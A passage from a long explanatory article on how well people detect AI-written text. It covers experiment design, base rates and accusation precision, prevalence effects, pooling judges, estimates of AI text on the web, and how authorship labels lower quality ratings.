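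Judges picked the warned writer's piece as the human-written one in 54.13% of pairs, and Tabach calculates that a gap this large would occur by chance only about 0.02% of the time. But that calculation treats all 1,999 choices as independent, even though they involve just 41 texts. Judges picked some texts as human about 30% of the time and others more than 70%, usually after reading only a 150-word preview.

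One warned writer never used the chatbot, and judges picked that writer's two pieces as human 72% and 76% of the time. Excluding this writer lowers the overall figure from 54.1% to 52.1%. Part of the effect may therefore come from judges correctly recognising human writing rather than from warned writers disguising AI text.

Tabach also looked at each text separately. Judges chose 15 of the 23 warned pieces as human more than half the time, compared with 5 of the 18 unwarned ones. Fisher's exact test on those counts gives a probability of about 3%, more than a hundred times the original figure. Even this is probably too low, because nearly everyone wrote two pieces, and pieces by the same person tend to be alike. The result is suggestive, but an experiment with a hundred writers and the same number of judgments would be much more informative.

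If warnings work this way, a school that announces it uses detection software will receive a different sample of AI text than a school that doesn't. Some students will stop using AI, and others may hide it better. Teachers at the two schools could then have different hit rates even if they were equally skilled.

### Sampling texts and treating them as a random factor

The right sample depends on what the researcher wants to know. To find out how well a model writes by default, they could take its first answer to each of many prompts from real users. To find out what careful writers can do with AI, they could recruit such writers and let them edit and select as they normally would. To estimate how much AI text readers miss in published work, they would need published texts with a recorded origin.

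The human texts should come from writers doing the same task, at the same length and with similar time to revise. If researchers select the best texts, they should choose from the same number of human and AI attempts and report that number. Setting these rules before generating any text prevents researchers from replacing a disappointing first batch without reporting it.

It also helps to give different readers different texts. In *Creating a digital poet*, each of the 50 participants judged three poems drawn at random from 20 by humans and three from 18 by the AI. The experiment therefore used 38 poems, though each participant read only six. If everyone had read the same six, the result would have depended much more on those particular poems.

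The analysis then has to account for differences between texts as well as between readers. One common way is a mixed-effects model, such as:

log-odds that reader i prefers the AI text in pair j = μ + rᵢ + pⱼ

Here μ is the typical preference, rᵢ is how far reader i leans towards AI texts, and pⱼ is how far pair j favours the AI text. Treating the pairs as a random factor means assuming that the values of pⱼ are draws from a wider distribution, whose spread the model estimates from the data. The uncertainty in μ then includes the chance variation in which pairs the researchers used. Leaving out pⱼ may be acceptable when estimating how other readers would judge the same pairs, but not when estimating how they would judge new ones.

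Köbis and Mossink included random effects for both readers and pairs of poems, and still found that readers slightly preferred the human poems in the first study. This method would not work for the *Times* quiz, because five pairs are too few to estimate well how much results vary between pairs.

A random factor also doesn't broaden a narrow sample. If a researcher generates 100 essays with one prompt and one model, the analysis can account for differences among those essays, but it can't estimate how much the results would change with another prompt. Ten essays from each of ten prompts would provide some information about this, as long as the analysis also included a random factor for the prompt.

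## How the share of AI text changes accuracy and suspicion

Experimenters choose what share of the texts in a detection study are AI-written, and they usually choose half. Clark and colleagues, Jakesch and colleagues, and *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks* all used an even mix. Even mixes are also the norm in lie-detection research, where *A Fresh View of the Veracity Effect in Deception Research* (2025) calls 50–50 mixes "ubiquitous".

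Few readers outside the laboratory see an even mix of AI and human text. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (Visokay, Pan and colleagues, 2026) estimates that in August 2026 about 24% of web pages contained text written or edited by AI, compared with under 6% of pages on .gov sites. The share of AI text affects readers' accuracy and the chance that a text they call AI is AI, even if they judge each text the same way. Readers may also become more or less willing to call a text AI when they know or sense how common AI text is.

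### Accuracy at different base rates

Call the share of AI texts, or base rate, π. A reader with hit rate H and false-alarm rate F is right about a share H of the AI texts and a share 1 − F of the human ones, so:

accuracy = πH + (1 − π)(1 − F)

Hee Sun Park and Timothy Levine published the equivalent formula for lie detection in 2001. People usually believe what they hear, so they judge honest statements more accurately than lies. As Levine explains, this makes their average accuracy rise in a straight line as the share of honest statements increases. Levine, Clare and colleagues varied that share in three experiments with a total of 568 people in *The Effects of Truth-Lie Base Rate on Interactive Deception Detection Accuracy*. Accuracy rose in a straight line in all three, whether the judges took part in the conversation or only watched it.

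Readers A (84% hits, 50% false alarms) and B (50% and 16%) from the earlier example are equally accurate on an even mix. If only 10% of the texts are AI-written, A's accuracy falls to 53% and B's rises to 81%, with no change in either reader's ability to tell the texts apart. If 90% are AI-written, A's accuracy is 81% and B's is 53%.

With 10% AI text, both readers also do worse than the 90% accuracy someone would get by calling every text human. High accuracy on an uneven mix is therefore evidence of skill only if it beats the score for always giving the more common answer.

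### How often an accusation is right

Suppose A and B each read 1,000 texts, 100 of them AI-written. A correctly accuses 84 and wrongly accuses 450, so only 16% of A's accusations are right. B correctly accuses 50 and wrongly accuses 144, for a precision of 26%. The general formula is:

precision = πH / [πH + (1 − π)F]

Much better detectors have the same problem when AI content is rare enough. *Trustworthy synthetic visual media* (2026) gives the example of a detector that catches 90% of synthetic images and wrongly flags 1% of real ones. If 1% of all images are synthetic, only about 48% of the images it flags are synthetic.

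The same formula is easier to use in the form of odds:

odds that an accusation is right = [π / (1 − π)] × (H / F)

With 10% AI text, the first term is 1 to 9. For nine out of ten accusations to be right, H would have to be 81 times F. H is about three times F for reader B, and 23 times F for the average expert in the first batch of *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks*. That expert would be right in 72% of accusations, compared with 96% on the even mix in the experiment. Because the hit rate H can't exceed 100%, a reader who already catches most AI text can greatly increase the ratio of H to F only by raising fewer false alarms.

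At the rates that Desai and colleagues found for Gemini 4 Carbon, which raised only one false alarm, 99% of its accusations would be right even if only 1% of the texts were AI-written. (A rate based on a single false alarm is uncertain, and the true figure could easily be several times higher.)

Jabarian and Imas (2025), in *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection*, name the false-negative and false-positive rates as the two key statistics for anyone who wants to use a detector. But estimating how likely a flagged text is to be AI-written also requires the share of AI text among similar texts, which may be hard to find. In October 2026 the Caine Prize for African Writing put its winning story under review after a journalist reported that a commercial detector had flagged nearly all of it. The author denies using AI. How likely the flag is to be right depends partly on the share of AI-written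 stories among entries for such prizes, and the share of AI text on the whole web is a poor substitute.

### The best threshold

A reader who knows the base rate can do better by moving their threshold. For any given text, the likelihood ratio is how many times more likely it is to seem this AI-like if AI wrote it than if a person did. Multiplying this ratio by the prior odds, π/(1 − π), gives the odds that the text is AI-written. Someone who wants to be right as often as possible should answer "AI" whenever those odds are better than even, which happens when the likelihood ratio is above:

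β = (1 − π)/π

Since ln β equals c × d′ in the simple model described earlier, the best threshold is at:

c = ln[(1 − π)/π] / d′

When 10% of the texts are AI-written, β is 9 and ln β is 2.20. For a reader with a d′ of 1, the best threshold is 2.70 standard deviations above the average human text and 1.70 above the average AI text. About 4.5% of AI texts exceed this threshold.

| Share of AI text | Best c when d′ = 1 | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | Accuracy | Accuracy of always giving the commoner answer |
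|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | +2.20 | 4.5% | 0.4% | 90.1% | 90% |
| 25% | +1.10 | 27% | 5% | 78% | 75% |
| 50% | 0 | 69% | 31% | 69% | 50% |
| 75% | −1.10 | 95% | 73% | 78% | 75% |
| 90% | −2.20 | 99.6% | 95.5% | 90.1% | 90% |

So a reader who misses 95% of AI text may be making the best possible use of a moderate ability, if the aim is to be right as often as possible. When 10% of texts are AI-written, that reader is right only a tenth of a percentage point more often than someone who never suspects anyone. Better readers can be less cautious. At the same base rate and with the best threshold, a reader with a d′ of 2 catches 46% of AI texts, and one with the experts' d′ of 3.2 catches 82%.

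Most people don't care only about how often they are right. If a false accusation is worse than a miss, or the other way round, the threshold should move accordingly:

β = [(1 − π)/π] × (cost of a false accusation / cost of a miss)

This is the same as accusing only when the probability that the text is AI-written exceeds the harm of a false accusation divided by the combined harm of a false accusation and a missed AI essay. A teacher who thinks that accusing an honest student is ten times as bad as missing a dishonest one should be at least 91% sure. If 10% of essays are AI-written and that teacher has a d′ of 1, they would catch about one AI essay in 30,000. A teacher as good as the experts could still catch 58% of AI essays, while accusing about one honest student in 760.

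An editor who only wants to pick out texts for a closer look might consider a miss nine times as bad as a false alarm. If 10% of the texts are AI-written, this weighting exactly offsets the base rate, so the best c is zero. The editor would then catch 69% of the AI texts, but four out of five flagged texts would be human. That is reasonable if a flag has no consequences for the writer, but terrible if people treat it as a final judgment.

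### Whether people move their thresholds

People searching for things in images become more cautious when those things are rare, a pattern called the prevalence effect. *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner, 2005) drew attention to it. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) reports that making targets rarer, with nothing else changed, can raise the share that people miss from about 10% to 30% or 40%.

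Experts show this effect too. WBUR's *Breast Tumors, Like Guns In Luggage, Missed Because They’re Rare* (2011) reports that radiologists missed 30% of cancers in ordinary clinical work, where cancer is rare, but only 12% of the same cases when half of the images showed cancer. Conversely, a study quoted in Schneier's *The Limits of Visual Inspection* found that people searching simulated baggage raised more false alarms when 98% of the bags contained a target.

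Caruso and colleagues combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. Each compared a condition where targets were rare (usually 2% to 5% of trials) with one where they appeared on about half the trials. When targets were rare, response bias shifted towards "no target" by an average of 1.80 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 1.46 to 2.14), but sensitivity hardly changed. The direction of the shift is much less doubtful than its size, which may be an overestimate because smaller studies reported larger shifts and more than half of the eligible comparisons lacked the necessary data.

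These results may not carry over to someone reading an article, because readers seldom learn who wrote a text. The shift was about one standard deviation larger in experiments where people were told after every trial whether they had been right. Most trials have no target, so this feedback keeps reminding people how rare targets are. Without feedback, some experiments found no shift. Judging texts is more like sorting items one at a time than searching a suitcase, and in sorting tasks, removing feedback can even reverse the effect, so that people widen their idea of what belongs in a category as it becomes rare. If people also narrow their idea of a category as it becomes common, readers might mistake more AI text for human writing as AI text becomes more common.

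### Evidence about AI text

Few experiments, if any, seem to vary the share of AI text while keeping the readers and the texts the same. Comparing existing experiments is a poor substitute because they differ in so many other ways, but they can still show whether readers' thresholds for calling a text AI-written suited the share of AI text they saw.

Readers in the LinkedIn experiment leaned towards "human", although so many posts were AI-altered that their best threshold would have been a c of about −1.55, a strong lean towards "AI". They were right 56.5% of the time, but would have been right 74% of the time if they had called every post AI. Presumably they didn't know how common the altered posts were and relied on whatever expectation they already had.

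*Blissful (A)Ignorance* (2025) gives a rough idea of what that expectation might be. Participants formed an impression of someone from a written message. Some believed that the sender had written it, some that AI had, and some heard that AI use was uncertain. If impressions in the uncertain group are a weighted average of those in the other two, the weight shows how likely people thought AI use was:

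implied probability of AI = (uncertain − human) / (AI − human)

People who were told that AI might have been involved judged the sender as if they put the chance of AI authorship at 19%, which makes a human author about four times as likely. Another group, who heard nothing about AI, judged the sender as if no AI had been involved, so raising the possibility changed what people assumed. The 19% figure depends on the weighted-average assumption, which would be wrong if, for example, people dislike uncertainty itself.

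An experiment on this question would need to vary both the real share of AI text and what readers are told about it. *Self-Generated Expectations of Hazard Prevalence Affect Virtual Search and Rescue* notes that expectations learned from experience affect visual search differently from those set by instructions. Telling readers that one text in ten is AI-written may likewise have a different effect from letting them learn this from experience.

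### Pooling several judges

Taking a majority vote among several people can increase misses when the target is rare. In *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI*, Epping, Caplin and colleagues (2026) first reanalysed experiments in which students sorted pictures of white blood cells into cancerous and non-cancerous ones. The students knew the share of cancerous cells in advance and got feedback only during practice. When 10% of the cells were cancerous, the average student missed 51.1% of them. Taking the majority of seven judgments for each picture reduced errors in most conditions, but at 10% it increased the misses.

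The reason is that voting exaggerates whatever the typical judge does. If each judge independently has a probability p of catching a target, a majority of three catches it with probability:

p³ + 3p²(1 − p)

If judges err independently, a majority vote catches more targets than a single judge when each judge catches more than half of them, and fewer when each catches less than half. With seven judges, voting raises a 70% catch rate to 87% and lowers a 40% rate to 29%.

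Voting can therefore remove false alarms without catching any more AI texts. If five readers like B judged each text independently and the majority decided, they would still catch 50% of AI texts, but their false-alarm rate would fall from 16% to 3%. If 10% of the texts were AI-written, their precision would rise from 26% to 64%. Real readers would gain less, since they often rely on the same misleading cues.

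Working together doesn't seem to solve the problem either. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes several attempts by Wolfe and colleagues to reduce misses, including putting two searchers on the same task. Misses fell only when they added short bursts in which targets were common and people got feedback, and this also increased false alarms.

Epping and colleagues tried something similar in a field experiment on DiagnosUs, an app where people label medical images and compete for small cash prizes. The 290 participants labeled a set of images, 20% of which showed cancerous cells. Mixed in with these were images with known answers, on which participants got feedback. For some participants 20% of the feedback images showed cancerous cells, and for others 50%. Some participants answered yes or no, and others gave a probability.

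When 20% of the feedback images showed cancerous cells, individuals missed roughly 35% to 40% of the cancerous cells and raised false alarms on 10% to 15% of the others. Balanced feedback lowered misses and raised false alarms, making the two error rates much more equal, even though the mix of images that participants were labelling stayed the same. So people's thresholds for calling a cell cancerous depended heavily on the mix in the feedback images.

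Combining nine yes/no answers per image still left 28% of cancerous cells undetected when the feedback was unbalanced. The researchers did much better by asking for probabilities and correcting them in two steps. First, they adjusted each person's probabilities p with the formula

ln[f/(1 − f)] = α ln[p/(1 − p)] + b

where f is the corrected probability, and α and b are the values that best fit that person's answers on the images with known answers. They then averaged nine people's corrected probabilities and adjusted the average in the same way. The final labels missed about 9% of cancerous cells, with about 3% false alarms.

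The first step alone made things worse, with the averages missing about 55% however many people contributed. They were systematically too low, since about three quarters of the images with an average between 29% and 43% were cancerous. This is probably because each corrected probability already allows for cancer being rare. When nine people independently see weak signs of it, their combined evidence is strong, but averaging their probabilities treats it as no stronger than one person's, which the second adjustment corrects.

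The method could in principle work for AI text, but it needs texts of known authorship that resemble the ones people are judging.

### How much text is AI-written

Estimates of real base rates depend on detection software, so its errors have to be removed from the total. If the true share is π, a detector flags a share πH + (1 − π)F of all texts. Solving for π gives:

π = (share flagged − F) / (H − F)

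Visokay and colleagues used a more elaborate version of this correction on 5.1 million pages from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web, covering January 2019 to August 2026. They estimated the false-alarm rate from pages archived before 2022, on the assumption that AI had written almost none of them. Their main detector flagged 4.5% of the older English-only pages and 28.5% of the older pages in both English and another language, even though they had set it to flag 1% of human text on a standard test. They took the hit rate from collections of known AI text, where it was about 72% for English and 36% for other languages.

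With the English figures, if a detector flagged 27% of pages, the estimated true share of AI-written pages would be (0.27 − 0.045)/(0.725 − 0.045), or 33%. Without the correction, the estimate would be 4.5% even if none of the pages were AI-written.

The researchers estimate that 22.9% to 24.4% of all pages contained AI-generated or AI-edited text in August 2026. The share was 32.8% for English-only pages and 17.0% for pages with no English. It was 29.5% on .com sites, 14.6% on .org and about 6% on .edu and .gov. It was also higher on sites that few others link to (27.5%) than on the most central sites (11.6%), so a typical page may be more likely to contain AI text than a page that many people read.

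That narrow range makes the estimate look more certain than it is. The researchers used a second detector on English pages, but by their own calculations it barely beat chance on web pages, so the result depends mostly on the first detector. The hit rates for other languages come from one collection of text written by 2023-era models. In an independent check, a newer commercial detector flagged only two of 20,100 pages from before 2022, which supports treating the first detector's flags on those pages as mistakes. The estimate also leaves out pages with under 500 characters of text and anything behind a login, including much of social media.

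Figures for other settings are less certain. Visokay and colleagues cite an audit of 186,000 articles from 1,500 American newspapers in summer 2025, which found AI use in roughly 9%, mostly at small local outlets. For books, Dibia cites research that found some AI text in more than half of new releases in 2025, but warns that detectors' accuracy varies sharply with how a text was produced. That figure also covers only new releases, not all the books in a shop. On the web, one analysis found that the AI share of newly published English articles was roughly stable from early 2025 to early 2026, while the AI share of all pages kept rising as new ones accumulated.

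All of these figures include human writing that AI has edited or added to, so the share of text that AI wrote from scratch, which is what most experiments use, must be lower. Even taking them at face value, an accusation is less reliable in each of these settings than on an even mix:

| Setting | Estimated share with AI text | Reader A's precision | Reader B's precision | Average expert's precision |
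|---|---|---|---|---|
| .gov pages | 5.8% | 9% | 16% | 59% |
| American newspaper articles | 9% | 14% | 24% | 70% |
| All web pages | 24% | 35% | 50% | 88% |
| English-only web pages | 33% | 45% | 60% | 92% |
| Typical experiment | 50% | 63% | 76% | 96% |

The base rate is also changing quickly. On .com sites, it rose from 7.0% in early 2024 to 29.5% in August 2026. To be right as often as possible, a reader with a d′ of 1 should have caught about 2% of the AI text on those sites at the first date and 36% at the second. Someone who measured only hit rates would conclude that this reader had become much better at recognising AI writing, even though only the share of AI text had changed.

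## What an authorship label does to ratings of quality

An authorship label can change how good people think a text is. To measure this effect, researchers show everyone the same text and randomly assign each reader a label attributing it to a person or an AI. Random assignment makes the two groups similar on average, so a reliable difference in their ratings must come from the label. If ratings are lower under the AI label, the difference is called a disclosure penalty.

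Comparing human texts labelled "human" with AI texts labelled "AI" can't isolate this effect, because the text and the label change together. Some experiments therefore use false labels too, so that human and AI texts each appear under both. The average rating is then:

rating = m + aW + bL + kWL

W is 1 if AI wrote the text and 0 if a person did. L is 1 if the text is labeled "AI" and 0 if it is labeled "human". The baseline rating is m, a is the effect of real AI authorship, b is the effect of an AI label on a human text, and k is how much that label effect differs for an AI text. When every label is true, W and L are equal, and the rating gap between AI and human texts is a + b + k. That gap could be zero because neither authorship nor labels affect ratings, or because the AI texts are better but the AI label lowers their ratings by the same amount.

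### Sixteen experiments on creative writing

*The Artificial Intelligence Disclosure Penalty*, by Raj, Berg and Seamans, reports the largest set of experiments. Between March 2023 and June 2024, they tested 27,491 people recruited online. Each person read one poem or short piece of prose and rated it for qualities such as creativity and enjoyment. ChatGPT had written the texts in all but one of the 16 experiments. The label attributed the text either to an AI or to a human, usually described as "a participant in a prior study". According to the University of Michigan's *Lit bots beware*, an AI label lowered ratings by 6.2% on average.

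Nothing the researchers tried reliably reduced the penalty. They varied the narrator, the emotional tone and the characters. They asked some readers to judge a text's artistry and others its objective quality and coherence. They also had people read articles about AI's impressive abilities beforehand, or gave the AI a name, a gender and a picture.

Some changes seemed to affect the penalty in one experiment, but the effect did not replicate. The penalty was smaller for stories about aliens in one experiment but not in the next. Humanising the AI made the penalty larger in one experiment, but this effect did not appear in two repetitions. With so many comparisons, a few were likely to look important by chance.

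Describing the text as a collaboration didn't reduce the penalty either. In the last experiment, 1,572 people read prize-winning stories by human authors from a competition held between 2018 and 2022. Ratings fell by 0.39 points when the stories were labelled as AI-written, and by the same amount when they were labelled as written by a person using an AI model. So an AI label can lower ratings of text that a person wrote without AI, as well as text by ChatGPT.

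Raj and colleagues think that readers give texts labelled "AI" lower ratings because they seem less authentic. Whenever the researchers measured perceived authenticity, controlling for it removed the penalty. But asking whether a text labelled "AI" is authentic is close to asking whether a person wrote it, so the answers may partly restate the label. The researchers also didn't vary authenticity separately from the label, so it is hard to show that authenticity caused the lower ratings.

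### True and false labels

Sydney Sears and Deena Skolnick Weisberg measured the effects of labels and real authorship together in *Bot or not* (2026), in *Judgment and Decision Making*. In their first study, 1,682 adults each read one of six short stories, three by people and three by ChatGPT on similar themes. (An earlier version reported 1,498 participants.) Half were told that a person had written their story and half that ChatGPT had, whether or not this was true. Some press reports describe the design wrongly. Il Foglio, for example, reported in *If the stories written by AI are more in line with* (2026) that every participant read all six stories, which would have let them compare the stories.

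Readers found the AI stories better and more absorbing than the human ones. They also rated stories higher on both measures when they believed a person had written them. In the formula above, a was positive and b was negative. The Star's *People cannot tell whether short stories are generated by AI* (2026) reports that the highest ratings went to AI stories presented as human. This is what we would expect if the two effects simply add up.

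The comparison of human and AI writing depends on three stories of each kind, and other stories might have reversed the result. The label comparison is less sensitive to the choice of stories because the same ones appeared under both labels. Its result also agrees with an earlier experiment described in the University of Florida's *People Hate Stories They Think Were Written by AI* (2024), in which people rated stories lower when they were labelled AI, regardless of who had written them.

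Two other experiments showed people a human text and an AI text side by side, with no labels, correct labels or reversed labels. Zhu, Weissburg and colleagues (2024), in *Human Bias in the Face of AI*, collected 16,200 judgments from Amazon Mechanical Turk workers. The workers chose the more readable of two encyclopedia introductions, the clearer and more relevant of two news summaries, or the more persuasive of two arguments. Haverals and Martin (2025), in *Everyone Prefers Human Writers, Including AI*, used 30 passages from Raymond Queneau's *Exercises in Style*, which retells one anecdote in many styles. They had GPT-4 write its own versions, then asked 556 people and 13 AI models to choose the passage that better matched a named style.

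| Task and judges | Chose the human text, no labels | Correct labels | Reversed labels | Effect of swapping labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Readability, people | 48.8% | 64.8% | 31.6% | 33.2 points |
| Summaries, people | 45.0% | 60.8% | 23.5% | 37.3 points |
| Persuasion, people | 48.9% | 63.7% | 31.6% | 32.1 points |
| Queneau's styles, people | 44.7% | 52.2% | 38.5% | 13.7 points |
| Queneau's styles, AI models | 50.6% | 70.2% | 35.9% | 34.3 points |

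The Queneau results show that correct labels can hide a preference. People chose GPT-4's version 55.3% of the time without labels and 47.8% of the time with correct labels. The second figure is not clearly different from an even split, so someone who saw only the correctly labelled results might conclude that readers found the two versions equally good.

The AI models reacted to the labels two and a half times as strongly as people did on the same task. But people in Zhu and colleagues' experiment reacted about as strongly as the models, so AI judges are not necessarily more biased than human ones. The task probably matters, because two competent summaries of the same article may differ so little that the label is the easiest basis for a choice, while a passage supposedly in Cockney dialect gives readers something definite to check. The Mechanical Turk workers also earned only about 42 to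 60 cents per task, which gave them little reason to read closely.

### Ratings, money and time

People can give an AI-labelled story lower marks and still want to finish it. Abel and Johnson (2025), in *AI Bias for Creative Writing*, gave 654 Americans a GPT-4 story about a professor struggling with the rise of AI. Everyone first read a short biography of the novelist Jason Brown. Half then read the story believing Brown had written it, while the other half learned that ChatGPT had.

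The researchers interrupted the story halfway through and asked readers what they would give to see the ending. Readers could offer part of a 50-cent bonus or up to six minutes of transcription work. The researchers then drew an amount at random, and anyone who had offered at least that much gave the drawn amount and read on. Under this rule, people do best by offering what the ending is worth to them.

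The AI label lowered an overall index of the story's quality by 0.28 standard deviations. Readers found the story more predictable, less authentic and less atmospheric when it was labeled as AI-written. But average offers of money and time differed by only 0.2 cents and 0.04 minutes, and reading time differed by about 2%. Among the 37% who said they would have paid more for human writing, the label lowered quality ratings by about 0.5 standard deviations, but they too offered about the same amount under either label.

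This result is not very surprising, because readers' offers depended only loosely on how good they thought the story was. A reader whose quality rating was one standard deviation higher offered 4.8 cents more on average. A fall of 0.28 standard deviations would therefore predict a drop of only 1.3 cents, from an average of about 18. The experiment could rule out only drops larger than roughly 2 to 3 cents, so it can't show that the penalty has no effect on spending.

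It also tested people who were already halfway through a story. A label might matter more to someone deciding whether to start one, or to a buyer who wants others to see them supporting human writers. Raj and colleagues also found no effect when they asked 864 people to give up a 10-cent bonus to read another text. But the AI label had no clear effect on most readers' ratings in that experiment, so this result adds little evidence.

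Sales of real books are harder to interpret. Holloway reports in *News Summary* that Tuhin Chakrabarty's study of self-published fiction found that books with signs of AI generation sold less than human-written ones. None of the books with substantial AI text disclosed it, so a label can't explain the gap. Buyers may have suspected AI, disliked the writing or never seen the books.

### Why some experiments find no penalty

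*Know Your Author*, by Michael Todasco and Joselyn Cesare, is the most direct challenge to the idea that an AI label lowers ratings. They had Claude 3.7 Sonnet write two stories of about 200 words and showed each participant one. The story was credited to "J. Taylor", described as an American short fiction writer, to Claude, or to no one. Average ratings on a seven-point scale were 4.72 with the human label, 4.52 with the AI label and 4.37 with no label. None of the differences was statistically reliable.

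But the average rating under the AI label was still 4% below the average under the human label, close to the 6.2% that Raj and colleagues found. With only 254 participants in three groups, the 95% range for the label's effect runs from a fall of about 0.64 points to a rise of 0.24. If the true penalty were 6.2%, an experiment of this size would detect it only about a quarter of the time. The result is therefore compatible with both no penalty and a penalty of the usual size.

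The labels did greatly affect how much work readers thought had gone into the story. The typical estimate of writing time was 148 minutes for J. Taylor and six minutes for Claude. Whichever label they saw, readers who gave longer estimates tended to enjoy the story more. Readers may value effort, but may also assume that a story they enjoyed took longer to write.

Some readers don't take in the label. In the same experiment, 43 of the original 300 participants couldn't say who the author was supposed to be, although they had seen the author line just before reading. If 14% of readers miss a label and the others mark the text down by 6.2%, the average penalty falls to 5.3%. Abel and Johnson made their label much harder to miss by adding a picture of a robot at a laptop or a person at a typewriter. People may also forget labels they did notice. Metzger, Bühler and colleagues (2026), in *Who—or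 What—Told You?*, found that people remembered poorly which content came from AI and which came from a person.

Todasco and Cesare excluded the 43 people who failed to recall the author, which created another selection problem. One group, which read one of the two stories under the human label, lost 27% of its readers this way, compared with 12% in the other groups. Random assignment had made the groups comparable, but the exclusions may have made them less so.

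The effect of a label also depends on readers' attitudes to AI. In *Know Your Author*, participants were on average 0.33 points less willing to recommend the story when the label named Claude. This gap shrank by about 0.8 points for each standard deviation by which a participant was more positive about AI, so a group of volunteers who liked AI only half a standard deviation more than these participants would show no gap. Recruiting readers who are interested in AI could therefore distort a study of labels as well as a study of detection. Neither Raj and colleagues nor Abel and Johnson found that familiarity with AI, as distinct from liking it, consistently changed the penalty.

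The Queneau experiment suggests that the penalty isn't always larger when readers see two labelled texts side by side, even though the contrast is then hard to miss. If an AI label lowers a text's perceived quality by 0.28 standard deviations, as in Abel and Johnson's experiment, readers should choose the human-labelled one of two equally good texts about 58% of the time. (The calculation is the same as for paired detection tests, with the label's effect in place of d′.) Readers of Queneau and GPT-4 chose the human-labelled passage 57% of the time, averaged over correct and reversed labels. In Zhu and colleagues' experiment the figure was 66% to 69%, which implies an effect at least twice as large as Abel and Johnson's.

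The type of story may also matter. Messingschlager and Appel (2022) found that an AI label made people less absorbed in contemporary fiction but not in science fiction. The study predates ChatGPT, and Raj and colleagues' inconsistent results for aliens and robots are another reason for caution. Their earlier paper, *Art-ificial Intelligence* (Raj, Berg and Seamans, 2023), reported no meaningful label effect for short stories, but their later and larger experiments showed one.

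An experiment with only two labels can't show whether the AI label lowers ratings or the human label raises them. Zhang and Gosline (2023) argue for the second explanation in their title, *Human favoritism, not AI aversion*. The low ratings of unlabelled stories in *Know Your Author* would fit that explanation, though the differences were small enough to be chance. A human label may also raise expectations through prestige if it names an acclaimed novelist like Jason Brown rather than an anonymous "participant in a prior study".

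### The penalty for the writer

Some of the penalty falls on the writer, even when readers don't change their opinion of the work. McGuire, in *Creative Collaboration With Artificial Intelligence Negatively Impacts Creator Reputation*, describes three experiments and a field survey about people who did creative work with either an AI or another person. Judgments of the work didn't differ reliably, but people thought less of creators who had used AI and, in the first study, believed they had put in less effort.

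Nakano, Takezawa and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reader Perception Shifts upon Disclosure of AI Authorship*, studied what happens when readers learn about AI's role in a text only after they have formed an opinion. They asked 261 people in Japan to read texts such as a gratitude letter, a news report and a passage from a novel, and to rate the author. GPT-4o had generated all the texts, but the researchers then told participants that AI had generated or edited a certain percentage of the text, from 0% to 100%. They highlighted the supposed AI sentences and asked the same questions again.

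After the disclosure, readers generally found the author less trustworthy, caring, competent and likeable. Ratings fell most for social and personal writing, and less among readers who knew more about AI. Asking the same questions twice may have exaggerated the change, because readers could take it as a hint that the new information should affect their answers. But the experiment resembles finding out that a friend's letter came from a chatbot.

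### Labels outside experiments

In an experiment, researchers assign authorship labels to texts at random. Elsewhere, writers mostly decide for themselves whether to disclose AI use, so comparing the ratings of labelled and unlabelled texts mixes the label's effect with differences between writers who disclose and those who don't.

Suppose a website has 700 human texts and 300 AI texts, and both kinds have an average quality of 6 out of 10. Only 30 of the AI texts are labelled as AI-written, and the label lowers their ratings by 6.2%. If the writers who disclose are mostly hasty users whose texts average 5, the labelled texts are rated 4.7 on average, while the unlabelled texts average 6.0. The label then appears to lower ratings by 1.3 points, although its actual effect is 0.3. If the writers who disclose are instead careful and their texts average 7, the labelled texts are rated 6.6, and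 the label appears to raise ratings.

The penalty gives writers a reason not to disclose that they used AI. Authors have lost publishing deals, or seen their books pulled from shelves, after accusations of using AI, according to Marketplace's *Can you tell the difference between human- and AI-written fiction?* (2026). Writers who disclose are fairly certain to be penalised, when they might never have been found out had they said nothing. A legal duty to disclose, like the one the University of Michigan says Congress has been considering, would make labelled texts more representative of AI-written text if writers obeyed it. It could also change what readers infer from a label, since they could no longer learn much about a writer from the fact of disclosure.

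Labels on some AI texts can also make the unlabelled ones seem more human than they are. If a share π of all texts are AI-written and a share s of those carry a label, the share of AI text among unlabelled texts is:

π(1 − s) / (1 − πs)

If 24% of texts are AI-written, roughly the estimate for web pages in August 2026, and a tenth of those are labelled, then 22% of unlabelled texts are AI-written. A reader who thinks that nine in ten AI texts are labelled would put that share at 3%. A label that few writers use could therefore mislead readers more than no label would, if it convinces them that AI text is normally labelled.

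Readers seem to treat unlabelled text as probably human-written. Participants in *Blissful (A)Ignorance* who heard nothing about AI did this, although 46% of the sample said they had used AI tools for their own messages in the previous two weeks. *Know Your Author* provides a rough estimate of how likely readers think AI authorship is. Readers of its unlabelled story typically guessed that it took 75 minutes to write, about half the estimate for J. Taylor but 12 times the one for Claude. If that guess is a weighted average of the other two estimates on the logarithmic scale the researchers used, readers put the chance of AI authorship at about 22%, though the data are compatible with anything from zero to 46%.

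The wording of a label creates further uncertainty, because a byline that mentions AI could mean that AI corrected the spelling or that it wrote the article. PsyPost's *Readers struggle to understand AI's role in news writing, study suggests* describes a study of how 269 adults interpret such bylines. Raj and colleagues found the same penalty for AI assistance as for full AI authorship, so a writer who discloses a little help may be penalized as much as one who discloses that AI wrote everything.

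### Is the penalty a bias?

The case for calling the penalty a bias is strongest when people are judging qualities that depend only on the text. A summary is equally clear whoever wrote it, and the workers in Zhu and colleagues' experiment could check it against the full article. Haverals and Martin asked their AI judges to explain their choices, and found that the same features counted in a passage's favour under one label and against it under the other. The penalty also harms people who are falsely accused of using AI, because the accusation has the same effect as a false label.

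A reader who isn't sure how good a text is might still reasonably take the author into account, in the same way that an investor considers who wrote a forecast. A simple version of this is:

rating = w × own impression + (1 − w) × expected quality for that kind of author

If readers give their own impression a weight of 80% and their prior expectation 20%, and they expect AI texts to be 1.5 points worse on average, an AI label should lower their rating by 0.3 points. The imaginary reader in the toupee example, who wrongly believed that AI writing was almost three points worse than human writing, would take off nearly 0.6 points. Using an expectation this way is sensible, but a selection effect made this reader's expectation too low.

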